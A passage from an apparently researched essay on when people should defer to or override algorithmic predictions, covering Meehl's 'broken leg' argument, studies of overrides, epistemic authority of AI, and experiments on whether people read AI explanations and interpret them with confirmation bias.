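Meehl also described a case in which a person should overrule the formula. An actuarial table shows that Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the table, because the injury is not in the data and makes it almost certain that he won't go.

Experts who override a formula often believe they have found a "broken leg", an unusual fact that the formula misses. Meehl accepted that a clinician may notice such a fact, but he wanted someone to count how often clinicians are right when they call a case different. If their record in such cases is worse than the formula's, their certainty is no reason to listen to them. This is why his book ends with the warning that "always the actuary will have the final word".

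*Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), a review by Dawes, Faust and Meehl, concludes that clinicians who are free to override a statistical rule find too many exceptions and change more right conclusions than wrong ones. In a 1984 study by Leli and Filskov, clinicians used intelligence test results to identify progressive brain dysfunction. A statistical rule was right in 83% of new cases. Experienced clinicians were right in 58% on their own and 75% when they also saw the rule's result, while inexperienced ones went from 63% to 68%. Both groups would have been right more often if they had always adopted the rule's answer.

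More recent evidence suggests that a minority of people can do better than an algorithm when they override it. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied American judges who could override an algorithm's bail recommendations. When overriding, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, and the researchers found some evidence that these judges made more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked. So some judges can recognise exceptions, but a judge who feels able to do so is probably among the 90% who do worse than the algorithm.

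### Information the system lacks

If student 2309 has just emailed the official that he has taken a full-time job in another city, she has found a broken leg and should probably override the prediction that he will graduate. If she merely thinks he seems unmotivated, her hunch is hard to check, and the grades in the classifier's data may already reflect whatever she noticed.

Lange gives a rule for such cases. A person should by default defer strongly to a system with an established advantage, but should withhold or reconsider deference under any of four conditions:

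- the question lies outside the domain in which someone has validated the system;
- there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors;
- a comparably reliable person or system disagrees;
- the person has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

Lange calls this a total evidence view, because the system's output counts as one weighty reason among others and does not replace them. The formula above fits this view better than it fits preemptionism, because it uses both the person's accuracy and the system's. A justified 90% confidence can therefore outweigh the output of a system that is right 75% of the time. A preemptionist could reply that people are so bad at spotting exceptions that they would do better never to try. The studies of overriding support this reply for most of their participants.

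The condition about independent reasons needs a stricter test than Lange gives it. Almost anyone can think of a factor a classifier did not use, and the official could cite motivation for every student on her list. Meehl's test would be to record the reason for each override when it is made and later check how often the overrides were right.

Lange also objects to preemptionism because of its effects on people who follow it. They may assume that a successful system has already taken their own reasons into account, and an AI system shows no hesitation that might warn them otherwise. A doctor who sets aside her own reasoning for an unexplained diagnosis has no reasons for the diagnosis she accepts. Over the years she may also lose the skill to notice a broken leg, a loss that would not be counted in a calculation about a single case.

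### Shared errors

The formula assumes that the person and the system make independent errors, which is unlikely if both rely on, say, grades. Fortunately, the conclusion does not depend on that assumption. Let $d$ be the share of cases in which they disagree. Cases that both get right add equally to both accuracies, so the share that only the system gets right always exceeds the share that only the person gets right by $s - h$. The two shares add up to $d$, which gives

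$$P(\text{system right} \mid \text{disagreement}) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{s - h}{2d}$$

This is still more than one half exactly when $s > h$. With independent errors, the official and the classifier disagree in 42.5% of cases, and the formula gives 0.62 again. If shared errors reduce their disagreements to 20% of cases, the figure rises to 0.75. The case for deferring when they disagree therefore gets stronger as their errors become more alike.

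Shared errors make agreement less reassuring. If the official and the classifier make independent errors, an answer they agree on is right 85% of the time. If they disagree in only 20% of cases, an answer they agree on is right 75% of the time, which is no better than the classifier alone, so the official would be mistaken to feel more confident because the classifier agrees with her.

### Unfamiliar cases

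A system's accuracy is measured on particular cases, which may differ from the one at hand. Ribeiro and colleagues' newsgroup classifier, for example, was 94% accurate on posts but only 57.3% accurate on web pages. Someone who could sort the web pages correctly 65% of the time should have deferred to the classifier on the posts but not on the web pages. By the formula, when the two disagreed about a web page, the classifier's chance of being right would have been only about 42%.

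A system's accuracy can also fall if the population changes, even when the task stays the same. Technology companies constantly retrain their models for this reason, but Recht notes that medical risk assessments may go unchanged for decades even though they become ineffective within years. An official whose classifier was trained on students from ten years ago can't rely on the accuracy it had then.

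An explanation may help here, since a chart full of irrelevant features suggests that the accuracy figure won't hold for new cases. Shen (2022) argues in *Trust in AI* that testing matters more. Doctors trust electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work, and heart patients with a new pacemaker check their pulse by hand at first but gradually come to trust the device. Shen defines trustworthiness as the probability that a model will do what the user needs on the user's own data, given all the available evidence about its behaviour. If there is plenty of data from the intended setting, the user can measure how the model performs. Otherwise, the user has to infer this from other evidence, and Shen concedes that looking inside the model can then be useful because it may require less data than testing. The official should therefore pay most attention to explanations when the classifier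 is new or the students have changed.

### Two cell markers

A hypothetical program looks for cancer cells in microscope images, using two protein clusters as markers. Marker A looks like part of any healthy cell, and marker B is large, dark and ugly. Given a random cancerous cell and a random healthy one, marker A ranks the cancerous cell higher 99% of the time and marker B 98.9% of the time. The two nearly always appear together in cancerous cells. An explanation shows that the program gives A slightly more weight than B. A doctor objects that B is obviously the more important sign and asks the developers to change the weights.

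The change would make the explanation more plausible to the doctor and the program slightly less accurate. It would add only about one wrong ranking in every thousand pairs, but it would have no medical benefit. If accuracy is all that matters, the doctor should leave the weights alone. The explanation didn't need fixing, because it described the program faithfully and anyone could check the fact the doctor found implausible, that A goes with cancer slightly more often than B.

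The example assumes that A's advantage is real and will last. In practice, a difference of 0.1 percentage points could easily be chance. A might also depend on how one laboratory prepares its slides, just as the wolves in the photographs could be identified by the snow, while B might reflect something about the disease that doctors have seen in many hospitals. It would then be reasonable to accept 0.1 points less measured accuracy for a marker that works everywhere. Doctors have a case for changing the weights if they can say why A might fail elsewhere and ask for a test on slides from another hospital, but not if they only find B scarier.

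### Authority, peer or instrument

The argument for deference doesn't require the system to understand anything. Someone who feels warm should accept a thermometer's reading of 15 degrees, even though the thermometer understands nothing. But philosophers disagree about whether an AI system can be an epistemic authority, a source whose superior position in some field gives other people reason to believe what it reports. The disagreement matters because some of them derive duties from this kind of authority. According to *Epistemic authority and medical AI* (Kerasidou and Kerasidou, 2025), Bjerring and Busch argue that doctors are obliged to defer to systems that outperform them.

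Hauswald's *Artificial Epistemic Authorities* (2025) argues that some AI systems qualify as epistemic authorities, and Lange agrees. On their view, a system is an authority if it is reliable and better placed to know, even if it has no beliefs or intention to communicate. Lange adds that few current systems meet the standard, because users also need ongoing checks on reliability and a way to notice when one of the four conditions holds. Narrow medical imaging systems that have gone through rigorous clinical validation come closest.

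Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024) reply in *Experts or Authorities?* that expertise requires understanding, which AI systems lack, and intellectual abilities that they do not show. The University of Zurich's Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine summarises their position as allowing AI only "weak authority" in certain contexts. But they think a person who successfully makes a system part of their own thinking can form a hybrid agent with it, and that this hybrid can be both an expert and an authority. However, the hybrid deserves its authority only if the person knows when to follow the system, which is still in doubt.

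Kerasidou and Kerasidou reject AI authority in medicine for another reason. They follow the philosopher Dylan Popowicz, who locates a doctor's authority in the methods of medicine and not in the doctor. They argue that medicine looks for causes, while machine learning finds correlations that may hold only in its training data, so doctors should treat it as a useful tool. They also consider London's objection that doctors prescribe lithium as a mood stabiliser without knowing why it works. They reply that medicine keeps trying to close such gaps, for instance through randomised trials.

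That answer is stronger for some questions than for others. A correlation can be enough to predict whether student 2309 will graduate, and that prediction can be checked. Why he might drop out and whether tutoring would help are questions about causes. Knowing the causes also helps people judge whether a correlation will hold when circumstances change, so the objection is strongest for unfamiliar cases.

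Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, reply to Boisseau's attack on the comparison between AI and human experts. They argue that AI need not be an expert to be a potential source of authority, and that it can be both a scientific instrument and an expert. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, a 2026 master's thesis, classes Hauswald's work among attempts to revise human-centred concepts to fit AI. If the classifier is more accurate than the official on students like this one and she has no information it lacks, she has reason to follow it whether or not it counts as an authority.

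A person could also treat the system as a peer. In *On the Ethics of Algorithmic Decision-Making in Healthcare*, Grote and Berens (2020) compare a doctor and an algorithm that reach different diagnoses to two equally competent colleagues who disagree. According to *The Deception of Certainty*, they then ask how much weight the doctor should give the algorithm's diagnosis. Grote and Berens also argue that machine learning brings trade-offs and does not straightforwardly improve clinical decisions.

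If the two are equally accurate, the formula gives each a probability of one half, and the doctor needs more evidence, such as another test. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* describes a way to combine their views by adding the probabilities they assign to each possible diagnosis and rescaling the totals. If the doctor puts the chance of a malignant tumour at 70% and the algorithm at 20%, the combined figure is 45%. This method gives both views equal weight, which is appropriate when the two are equally accurate but makes the result less accurate than it could be when one is better.

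Disagreeing with an algorithm also differs from disagreeing with a colleague because two doctors can explain their reasoning and find each other's mistakes. *Physicians' required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings* (2025), a systematic review, reports the argument that an algorithm can never adequately justify its reasoning in this way. A doctor can examine a chart of feature scores, but she can't ask follow-up questions, such as whether the algorithm took account of last year's scan. Still, Grote and Berens observe that doctors and algorithms have different training and reason in different ways. This difference favours using both, because a doctor and an algorithm are likely to share fewer errors than two doctors from the same medical school, which makes their agreement more informative.

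### Responsibility for the outcome

Many people think a doctor should have the last word even against an accurate system. In *German medical students' views regarding artificial intelligence in medicine*, a 2022 cross-sectional survey, 82.5% of 833 students agreed that the doctor's judgment should prevail when it conflicts with that of a well-tested and accurate algorithm, while 8.4% agreed that the algorithm's should. The question did not state which of the two was more accurate, so students could give the first answer and still think a doctor should defer to a more accurate system. Obstetricians and midwives interviewed for *AI-driven decision support systems and epistemic reliance* (2024) were willing to take a reliable system's output into account, but did not regard it as an authority that should change their beliefs.

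One reason to give the doctor the final decision is that she has to answer for it. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (2026) considers whether an algorithm, a second doctor or the patient should settle a disagreement. A second doctor takes time and may add subjectivity, and patients often cannot assess either side. The doctor therefore remains responsible for making sure the decision serves the patient's interests and doesn't just follow the model's forecast. But being answerable doesn't make her diagnosis more likely to be right, and a doctor who overrides a more accurate system without good evidence also has to answer for the harm that follows. The prospect of blame can also distort her decision. *Trade-offs in algorithmic clinical decision making* (2020), a blog post on Grote and Berens's article, notes that uncertainty about an algorithm can make doctors averse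 to risk and their diagnoses worse.

Responsibility can still give a person good reason to act against a prediction that is probably right, because some mistakes are worse than others. Suppose the official expects a student to drop out and the classifier predicts that he will graduate. If both outcomes are equally common and equally hard to predict, he has a 38% chance of dropping out. She should offer him tutoring if losing a student who needed help is more than about 1.6 times as bad as giving a tutoring place to one who did not. She can do this while accepting that the classifier is probably right, and without finding anything wrong with its explanation.

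## Explanations that go unread

An explanation can help the official find the students the classifier is wrong about only if she reads it. Spillner and colleagues set out to compare ways of presenting explanations and assumed that participants would read them, but found that many spent only a few seconds on each one. They set their original questions aside and used the data to work out when people study an explanation and when they change their minds.

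### The student drop-out experiment

The analysis covers 283 people recruited through Prolific, which pays people to take part in online studies. Their average age was 28, and 108 of them were students. Each person predicted whether 15 university students would graduate or drop out, using the two-step procedure. The system was right about 11 of the 15. Nobody learned during the task whether an answer was correct.

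In the prediction-only condition, 72 people saw only the system's answer. In the other three conditions, 74 people also saw the influential entries in the student's record highlighted in green or red, 63 saw a bar chart of feature scores, and 74 saw the same kind of information written out in several paragraphs.

In the second of two rounds of data collection, the researchers hid an attention check inside one explanation, asking participants to choose the option that contradicted both the student's data and the system. Of those who had passed an ordinary attention check in the questionnaire, 87% failed this one. The accuracy figures did not support the researchers' first conclusion that almost nobody had taken the task seriously. Final answers given within two seconds were right 75.1% of the time, compared with 66.8% for those that took more than twenty.

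The hidden test also involved the easiest student in the set. Every participant had already given the right answer and the system agreed, so people had very little reason to read the explanation. Someone who noticed the odd instruction and ignored it would also have failed. It would therefore be a mistake to apply the 87% to explanations in general.

The timings suggest that agreement itself makes people hurry. When the system agreed with a participant's first answer, the second decision took 54% as long as when it disagreed (95% interval 48% to 62%). This held across all four conditions.

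When the system disagreed with them, participants switched to its answer 42.9% of the time. They switched in 48% of disagreements when it was right, and gave up a right answer in 34% when it was wrong. So they had some ability to tell good advice from bad, but they still rejected about half of its corrections.

The format of the explanation affected how long people took and how often they switched. The table compares each format with the prediction-only condition.

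| Format | Time on second decision | Odds ratio for switching | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighting | 1.9 times as long | 1.5 | 0.6 to 3.4 |
| Bar chart | 3.2 times as long | 4.9 | 1.2 to 20.7 |
| Text | 4.0 times as long | 6.5 | 2.0 to 21.7 |

With an odds ratio of 6.5, someone who would switch in 30% of disagreements without an explanation would switch in about 74% with one, which is roughly two and a half times as often, not 6.5 times. The ends of the interval correspond to 46% and 90%. Text and bar charts therefore appear to have made people more willing to switch, but the size of the increase is very uncertain.

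The estimate for text is also specific to people with no previous experience of AI. For those with some experience, the model's figures imply an odds ratio of only about 1.8. Inexperienced participants who got text switched almost equally often when the system was right (76.7% of disagreements) and when it was wrong (73.3%). Experienced participants who got text did better, switching in 51.1% and 36.9% of disagreements respectively. But with bar charts, experienced participants switched slightly more often when the system was wrong (59.0%) than when it was right (53.0%). The researchers described these subgroups without testing the differences.

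These findings come from an exploratory analysis, in which the researchers had no predictions to confirm and looked for patterns after seeing the data. The comparison between formats is also weaker because the groups took part in different rounds. The prediction-only and highlighting groups were in the first round, for which the researchers fixed the system's answers in advance and then worked out matching feature scores. The bar chart and text groups were in the second, for which the researchers used a real classifier limited to the same accuracy. The classifier may have been wrong about different students, so some of the apparent effect of text and charts could come from the difference between rounds.

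People who had taken longer over their first answer were less likely to change it. The researchers estimated that each doubling of the time was associated with an 18% fall in the odds of switching, although the figure would be nearer 13% if their model used natural logarithms. They suspect that people grow attached to an answer they have worked on. First answers were no more accurate after twenty seconds (64.6%) than after two (65.4%), so longer thought does not seem to have given people better reasons to keep their answers, though they may have taken longer on harder cases.

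### What the clock measures

The time before a second decision includes reading the explanation, looking back at the student's record, thinking, and possibly interruptions. Participants took four times as long with a text explanation as with none, but a longer text takes longer to read even for someone who learns nothing from it. The text on student 2309 is about 270 words long and takes about a minute to read. Across all conditions, half of the final decisions took less than 5.9 seconds, so many participants must have skimmed or skipped the explanations.

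How long someone takes does not prove whether they ignored the explanation or weighed it. A person who takes little time may have seen the green highlighting on the exam results at a glance and needed nothing more, while someone who takes longer might have spent a minute looking for reasons to keep their first answer. Timings also can't separate the influence of the explanation's content from that of its presence. Spillner and colleagues compare this with their own use of chatbots that cite sources, where they often notice that there is a source without checking what it says.

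Eye tracking at least shows where people look, though not what they understood. Researchers have used it with physicians and in the hospital study described below.

### Whether checking is worth the effort

Participants who skipped explanations may have been lazy, or they may have judged correctly that reading them was not worth the effort. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, defend the second view. They treat overreliance as the result of a choice people make, often unconsciously, by weighing effort against benefits. People can accept the prediction, solve the task alone, or use the explanation to check the prediction. Accepting takes no effort but leaves the prediction's mistakes in place. People will check the prediction when this takes less effort than solving the task and improves accuracy enough to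 be better than accepting.

The choice between checking and accepting can be written as a simple inequality. Let $s$ be the system's accuracy, $q$ the accuracy a person reaches after checking, $v$ the value of a right answer and $c$ the effort of the check, in the same units as $v$. Checking is worthwhile when

$$(q - s)\,v > c$$

Suppose the system is right 80% of the time, a right answer earns 50 cents, and checking always leads to the right answer. Checking then earns an extra 10 cents on average, so a person should check if that seems worth the effort to them. If a right answer earns only 1 cent, checking adds a fifth of a cent on average, and hardly anyone should bother.

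The same reasoning explains why people hurry past an explanation when they agree with the AI. If the official and the classifier make independent errors, as in the earlier example, their answer is right 85% of the time when they agree, so a perfect check could add at most 15 percentage points. When they disagree, the classifier is right only 62% of the time, so a perfect check could add up to 38 points. The official therefore has more than twice as much to gain from reading the chart when the classifier disagrees with her, even if she is equally conscientious about every student.

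Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that many earlier experiments found no benefit from explanations because checking an explanation was about as much work as doing the task. In one of these experiments, people judged the calories in a photograph of a meal, and the explanation listed the calories of each ingredient. To check it, people had to estimate the calories in every ingredient and add them up, which is no easier than estimating the calories in the whole meal.

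### The maze experiments

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the account with mazes, because they could change a maze's difficulty while keeping the explanation equally easy to check. Each maze had four possible exits, only one of which could be reached from the start. A simulated AI named an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people achieved alone in pilot tests. The explanation was the AI's route, drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who followed it carefully could see the mistake.

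The five experiments used a one-step procedure and had 731 participants in total, all recruited through Prolific in the United States. Participants first practised alone, then with the AI, and found out whether each practice answer was right.

In the first experiment, 340 people worked on mazes of three sizes, with or without the highlighted route. On small mazes (10 by 10 squares), the route made no difference to overreliance, as the researchers had predicted, because people could easily solve these mazes themselves. On large mazes (50 by 50), it reduced overreliance, also as predicted, and raised accuracy in an exploratory analysis. The researchers had also expected a reduction in overreliance on medium mazes (25 by 25) but did not find one. They suggest that these mazes were still too easy.

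The second experiment made the explanation harder to use. Another 170 people got the route as a list of directions ("left, up, right, up"), which they had to trace through the maze. They accepted more wrong answers than people with the highlighted route, on both medium and large mazes, and did no better than people who had no explanation.

In the third experiment, the researchers made the AI's mistakes on large mazes as obvious as they could. In one version, the highlighted route stopped where it hit a wall. In another, it turned blue beyond the wall. Nobody who saw the blue version accepted a wrong prediction, but that group had only 15 people, who each saw three wrong predictions, and the experiment was exploratory.

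The fourth experiment varied the bonus for solving a maze correctly. Each of 114 people received 1 cent per correct maze in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. Overreliance was lower with the larger bonus, and also lower among people who saw the highlighted route.

The fifth measured how much people valued explanations. The researchers repeatedly offered 76 people a choice between doing a maze with only the AI's suggestion for 100 credits and doing one with the suggestion and an explanation for fewer credits. They lowered the second offer whenever a participant took it and raised it whenever the participant refused, until the two options seemed equally good. People evidently noticed how much work an explanation saved them. They gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted route on medium mazes than on small ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted route than for written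 directions.

These results are good evidence that people respond to effort and reward, and that explanations can reduce overreliance even when nobody is forced to read them. They are weaker evidence that explanations will do so elsewhere. The researchers had first tried the idea twice with questions about Wikipedia articles, where the harder version had five paragraphs to search instead of one. They saw no large effect and stopped early. Many participants had scanned for key words, so the longer text was hardly more work. That is a fair reason to change the task, but it means the evidence for the account comes from a task the researchers chose because it suited the account.

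Mazes are also unusual because following the AI's route to the exit shows either that the exit is right or, if the route crosses a wall, that the AI made a mistake. By contrast, the official can read student 2309's SHAP chart in ten seconds and learn that his grades counted in his favour, but is as unsure as before whether he will graduate. In the inequality, $c$ is small but so is $q - s$, and a simpler chart would only reduce $c$. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and add that their tasks had low stakes and that some participants enjoyed them. In Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), Vasconcelos says that developers have few kinds of explanation that take much less work to check than the task itself, and may need to build some.

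*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports two further experiments, in which 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Participants saw a suggested solution with a full explanation, a partial one or none. The partial explanations reduced overreliance, although they presumably left readers more to work out. If overreliance depended only on the effort of checking, they should have worked poorly. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that designs that force people to think work by making it harder to accept a prediction without examining it. This may well be true, but it makes their account harder to refute, since a drop in overreliance can then support it whether the explanation became easier or harder to use.

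### Shift planners who looked but did not change their decisions

Even when people look at an explanation, it may not affect their decision. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) tested a prototype that suggests changes to a hospital ward's shift plan. The 16 participants all worked at a hospital. Twelve were ward managers or their assistants, who regularly draw up such plans, and four were registered nurses. Each person wore eye-tracking glasses and thought aloud while accepting or declining six suggestions with explanations and six without, in varying order.

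A typical suggestion was to give a certain nurse the day off on 7 March. The explanation was a short line of grey text underneath, such as "reduction of overstaffing". The system used a set of rules to find changes that would reduce a penalty score for staffing problems and broken regulations. The explanation named the part of the score that the change reduced most, so it was faithful to how the system produced the suggestion.

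With explanations, participants spent about 24% of their looking time on the suggestions, compared with 19% without, and about 65% on the shift plan, compared with 73%. They accepted an average of 4.50 of the six suggestions with explanations and 4.44 without, and their confidence in their decisions was also almost the same. Yet most of those who engaged with the explanations called them useful, and several said that explanations made them more willing to follow the advice, although three people never noticed the explanations.

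Rollwagen and colleagues conclude that the explanations replaced independent checking. They think participants took the grey text as reassurance and looked less at the plan, where they could have found out whether a suggestion was sensible. That would be worse than not reading the explanations. But the eye-tracking results could also arise simply because the added text gave people more to look at in the panel, which would lower the share of time spent on everything else even if they checked the plan as thoroughly as before. Participants did spend less time on the plan on average (104 seconds compared with 124), but the researchers do not regard this difference as reliable.

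The unchanged number of accepted suggestions is also hard to interpret. With 16 people, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. The results also don't separate good suggestions from bad ones, so if an explanation led someone to accept one more good suggestion and reject one more bad one, the total would not have changed. Most of the participants were experienced planners who could see from the staffing numbers at the top of the plan that a shift was overstaffed, so they may have learned nothing from the words "reduction of overstaffing".

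### Reasons for not wanting to know

The cost-benefit account covers effort and reward. *Not All Explanations Are Sought* (Beretta and Rinzivillo, 2026), a position paper without new data, proposes a wider set of motives. The set comes from Tali Sharot and Cass Sunstein, who argued in 2020 that people estimate the value of information in three ways before deciding whether they want it.

The first is instrumental value, whether the information will help them decide or act. The official has no use for a chart if the tutoring places are already full. The second is hedonic value, how the information will make them feel. She may not want to discover that she overlooked a student's failed exams. The third is cognitive value, whether the information will improve their understanding of something they care about. A chart about a student she knows well may seem to offer nothing new. Each estimate can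 be positive, zero or negative, and a negative one leads people to avoid information even when it would take no effort to read.

Beretta and Rinzivillo mainly add that people get these estimates wrong in predictable ways. Someone who thinks the system is generally reliable will see little instrumental value in checking it. People overestimate how bad unwelcome news will make them feel, so they may skip a list of a system's limitations. They also tend to believe they understand a familiar system better than they do. An official who has used the classifier for a year may feel that she knows how it works and stop opening the charts just when its behaviour has changed.

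People can also make the opposite mistake and seek explanations that don't help them. For example, someone may repeatedly ask why a system forecasts a bad outcome because they believe that understanding the forecast will let them change the outcome, when it depends on things outside their control.

The student drop-out experiment offers a rough test of the hedonic motive. Participants spent about twice as long on explanations when the AI disagreed with them, whereas they would have spent less time if people generally avoided explanations that might show them to be wrong. However, being wrong about a stranger's degree in a paid online task is hardly painful, and the motive could be much stronger for a doctor who has already told a patient the diagnosis. Still, the timings suggest that in everyday cases people skip explanations because they expect to learn nothing from them, usually because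 the AI agrees with them.

### When agreement hides a mistake

That expectation is often right. If the official and the classifier both correctly predict that student 2309 will graduate, she loses nothing by skipping the chart. Even when both are wrong, the chart helps only if it contains something she would recognise as a sign of the mistake. She has hundreds of students to get through, so it is reasonable for her to save her attention for the disagreements.

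Ignoring the explanation does harm when the official and the classifier make the same mistake and the explanation could have exposed it. Suppose they both predict that another student will drop out because her record shows no grades for the second semester. The bar chart shows the missing grades as by far the largest factor. The official knows that this student spent the semester abroad and that the partner university sends its grades late. If she had looked at the chart, she might have realized why the grades were missing. But she didn't look, because she had already reached the same conclusion as the classifier. The student is now on the wrong list, and the two judgments that put her there appear to be independent.

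The official can't tell the two situations apart, because she can't know which agreements hide a mistake until she has looked at the chart. The cases where she most needs the chart are among those where she feels she needs it least. Some interfaces remove this choice by showing the system's verdict only when it contradicts hers, as in Kokje and colleagues' face-matching experiment.

Shared mistakes are probably not rare. In the drop-out experiment, participants' first answers were right 65.5% of the time and the system's about 73%. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong in about 9% of decisions, or more if they tended to be wrong about the same students. Yet participants changed an answer that matched the system's in only 0.68% of cases. Even if every one of those changes corrected a shared mistake, more than nine in ten shared mistakes would have remained.

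Reading the explanations might not have corrected them. Participants knew nothing about the students beyond the records, so they had no equivalent of the semester abroad, and a careful reader might have found the chart as convincing as the prediction. The hidden instruction doesn't show whether reading would have helped, because it appeared in a case where everybody was right. To measure the harm unread explanations do, researchers would have to pick cases where the person and the system make the same mistake and the explanation contains a clue to it, then compare people who have to read the explanation with people who can skip it.

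## Explanations judged by whether they agree with the reader

An official who reads every chart may still judge it by whether it matches what she already thinks. Psychologists call this confirmation bias. People seek out and more readily accept information that supports their view, and they discount what contradicts it. *What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026) draws on a review by Nickerson, who describes the bias as a mostly unintentional part of everyday reasoning that affects what people search for, how they interpret ambiguous evidence and what they remember. It grows stronger when a person has committed to a belief or wants it to be true, when the evidence is ambiguous, and when the source seems credible. The two-step procedure requires such a commitment, and a chart with bars pointing both ways is often ambiguous.

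### Misreading, lenient checking and selective updating

Confirmation bias can affect the reader of an explanation in several ways, which call for different remedies. One is that the reader misreads the explanation. For example, an official who expects student 2309 to drop out can focus on the short bar for his third-choice application, while a colleague who expects him to graduate points to the exams. Both think the chart supports them, although the bar lengths clearly support the colleague.

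The official may also check leniently, searching a chart for flaws when it contradicts her but accepting it when it agrees. Participants in the student drop-out experiment hurried past explanations when the system agreed with them, but someone who reads every word can also be lenient. *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (Pafla, Larson and Hancock, 2024) cites comments that Morrison and colleagues collected from participants in an earlier study. Explanations reassured people when they supported a person's own assessment, whether or not that assessment was right. When an explanation contradicted them, people criticised the AI or let it mislead them.

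Selective updating concerns what the official later believes about students in general. Suppose a month of charts shows her that the classifier relies heavily on grades, which she always considered important, and on age at enrolment, which she never did. If she becomes surer about grades but doesn't change her opinion of age, she has updated selectively. A clearer chart would help prevent misreading, and an enforced pause might help prevent lenient checking, but neither would do much about selective updating, because it can happen to someone who has understood the chart perfectly.

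### A lending game with and without explanations

Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz studied how explanations change people's beliefs about features in *Expl(AI)ned* (2023). In their first experiment, 607 people recruited through Prolific played the investor in a lending game. In each round, an investor could keep 10 units of money or lend them to a borrower. Investors who lent the money ended the round with 20 units if the borrower repaid them and nothing if the borrower did not. The borrowers were real people who had chosen whether to repay in an earlier study, and the researchers paid everyone according to the results.

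Investors saw ten traits of each borrower, such as patience, competitiveness and whether he had older siblings. The researchers deliberately picked traits that few people would have strong opinions about. Each investor first made ten decisions alone, then twenty with the help of a classifier that predicted whether the borrower would repay. At this second stage, one group saw only the prediction, while the other also saw LIME scores for all ten traits as coloured bars. Finally, everyone decided alone again about the ten borrowers from the first stage, without knowing they were the same people. Nobody learned during the game whether a loan had paid off.

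The researchers inferred from these decisions how much weight investors gave each trait. Investors who saw only a prediction relied less on the traits, as one would expect of people given a ready-made answer. Explanations moved investors' weights closer to the classifier's. The weight on competitiveness, which the bars showed was an important warning sign, grew by 240%, and the weight on patience grew by 95%. Investors had initially relied most on agreeableness, but they cut its weight by 45% when the bars showed that it hardly affected the classifier's predictions.

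Investors relied less on their favourite reason while they could see the explanation, which fits poorly with a simple story in which people accept only what they already believe. They also gave the prediction 27% less weight when it came with an explanation, although they expected it to be about equally accurate either way (72% with explanations and 71% without). They seem to have adopted some of the classifier's reasoning and used it to reach their own conclusions.

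In the final stage, when the help was gone, investors who had seen only predictions weighed the traits much as they had at the beginning, whereas those who had seen explanations had changed how they judged borrowers. Bauer and colleagues find confirmation bias in these lasting changes. People accept what fits their existing beliefs more readily than what contradicts them, so misconceptions can survive the explanations and even accumulate. A second experiment examined this asymmetry more closely with 153 professionals from the German property industry, who estimated the listing prices of real apartments, some of them with the help of predictions and SHAP scores. The researchers also tracked the professionals' beliefs about how features such as a balcony relate to the price. The changes in belief carried over into related decisions that the explanations were not meant for.

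Suppose the official wrongly believes that older students usually drop out, and the classifier gives age a small weight in that direction. Every chart with a short bar for age then looks to her like further confirmation. After a hundred charts, she may be far surer about age than the classifier's weight justifies, and she will apply that belief to students the classifier has not assessed.

The 2021 working paper that preceded the article, also called *Expl(AI)ned*, distinguishes the asymmetric changes in belief that the researchers measured from their interpretation of those changes as confirmation bias. Another interpretation is possible, at least in the lending game. Without feedback, investors could not check a surprising claim about siblings, so they had some reason to take it less seriously than a claim that fitted their experience. Later work suggests that reasons that contradict people's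 views can still influence them, as they did in the 2025 study of self-assessment by von Zahn and colleagues.

### When it is reasonable to discount a source that disagrees

A person who thinks less of a system because it contradicts her is not necessarily biased. Suppose she is justifiably 80% sure of her answer to a yes-or-no question. Knowing nothing about the system, she thinks it equally likely to be 90% accurate or no better than a coin flip, and she has no reason to think it errs on the same cases as she does.

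If the system is the accurate kind, it will contradict her when it is right and she is wrong ($0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.18$) or when it is wrong and she is right ($0.1 \times 0.8 = 0.08$), so in 26% of cases. A coin-flip will contradict her in 50%. When a disagreement occurs, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

$$P(\text{accurate} \mid \text{disagreement}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.26}{0.5 \times 0.26 + 0.5 \times 0.50} \approx 0.34$$

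The probability that the system is the accurate kind has fallen from 50% to about 34%. To find out whether she should keep her answer, she can use the system's average accuracy across the two possibilities, which is 70%:

$$P(\text{her answer is right} \mid \text{disagreement}) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.3}{0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.7} \approx 0.63$$

She should therefore keep her answer and think less of the system. In doing both, she follows the rule exactly, though an observer might suspect confirmation bias. If the system had agreed with her, she would have thought better of it.

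| | Before | System agrees | System disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that the system is the accurate kind | 50% | 60% | 34% |
| Probability that her answer is right | 80% | 90% | 63% |

The bottom row shows that she has to become less sure of her answer after a disagreement, even though the rule allows her to keep it. Her confidence should fall by 17 points, which is more than the 10 points it should rise after an agreement. Someone who dismisses the system and remains 80% sure has ignored evidence.

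A person who updates her beliefs flawlessly can still badly misjudge a system if she starts out overconfident. Suppose she feels 80% sure of every answer but is right only 60% of the time, and the system is 90% accurate. She and the system will agree in only 58% of cases. Each agreement multiplies her odds that the system is accurate by 1.48 (0.74 divided by 0.50), and each disagreement multiplies them by 0.52. After 100 cases with 58 agreements, she will put the probability that the system is accurate at less than 1%. Because her mistake is overconfidence, learning the true answers would help her, but a warning about confirmation bias would not.

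### Evidence of bias beyond reasonable doubt about the source

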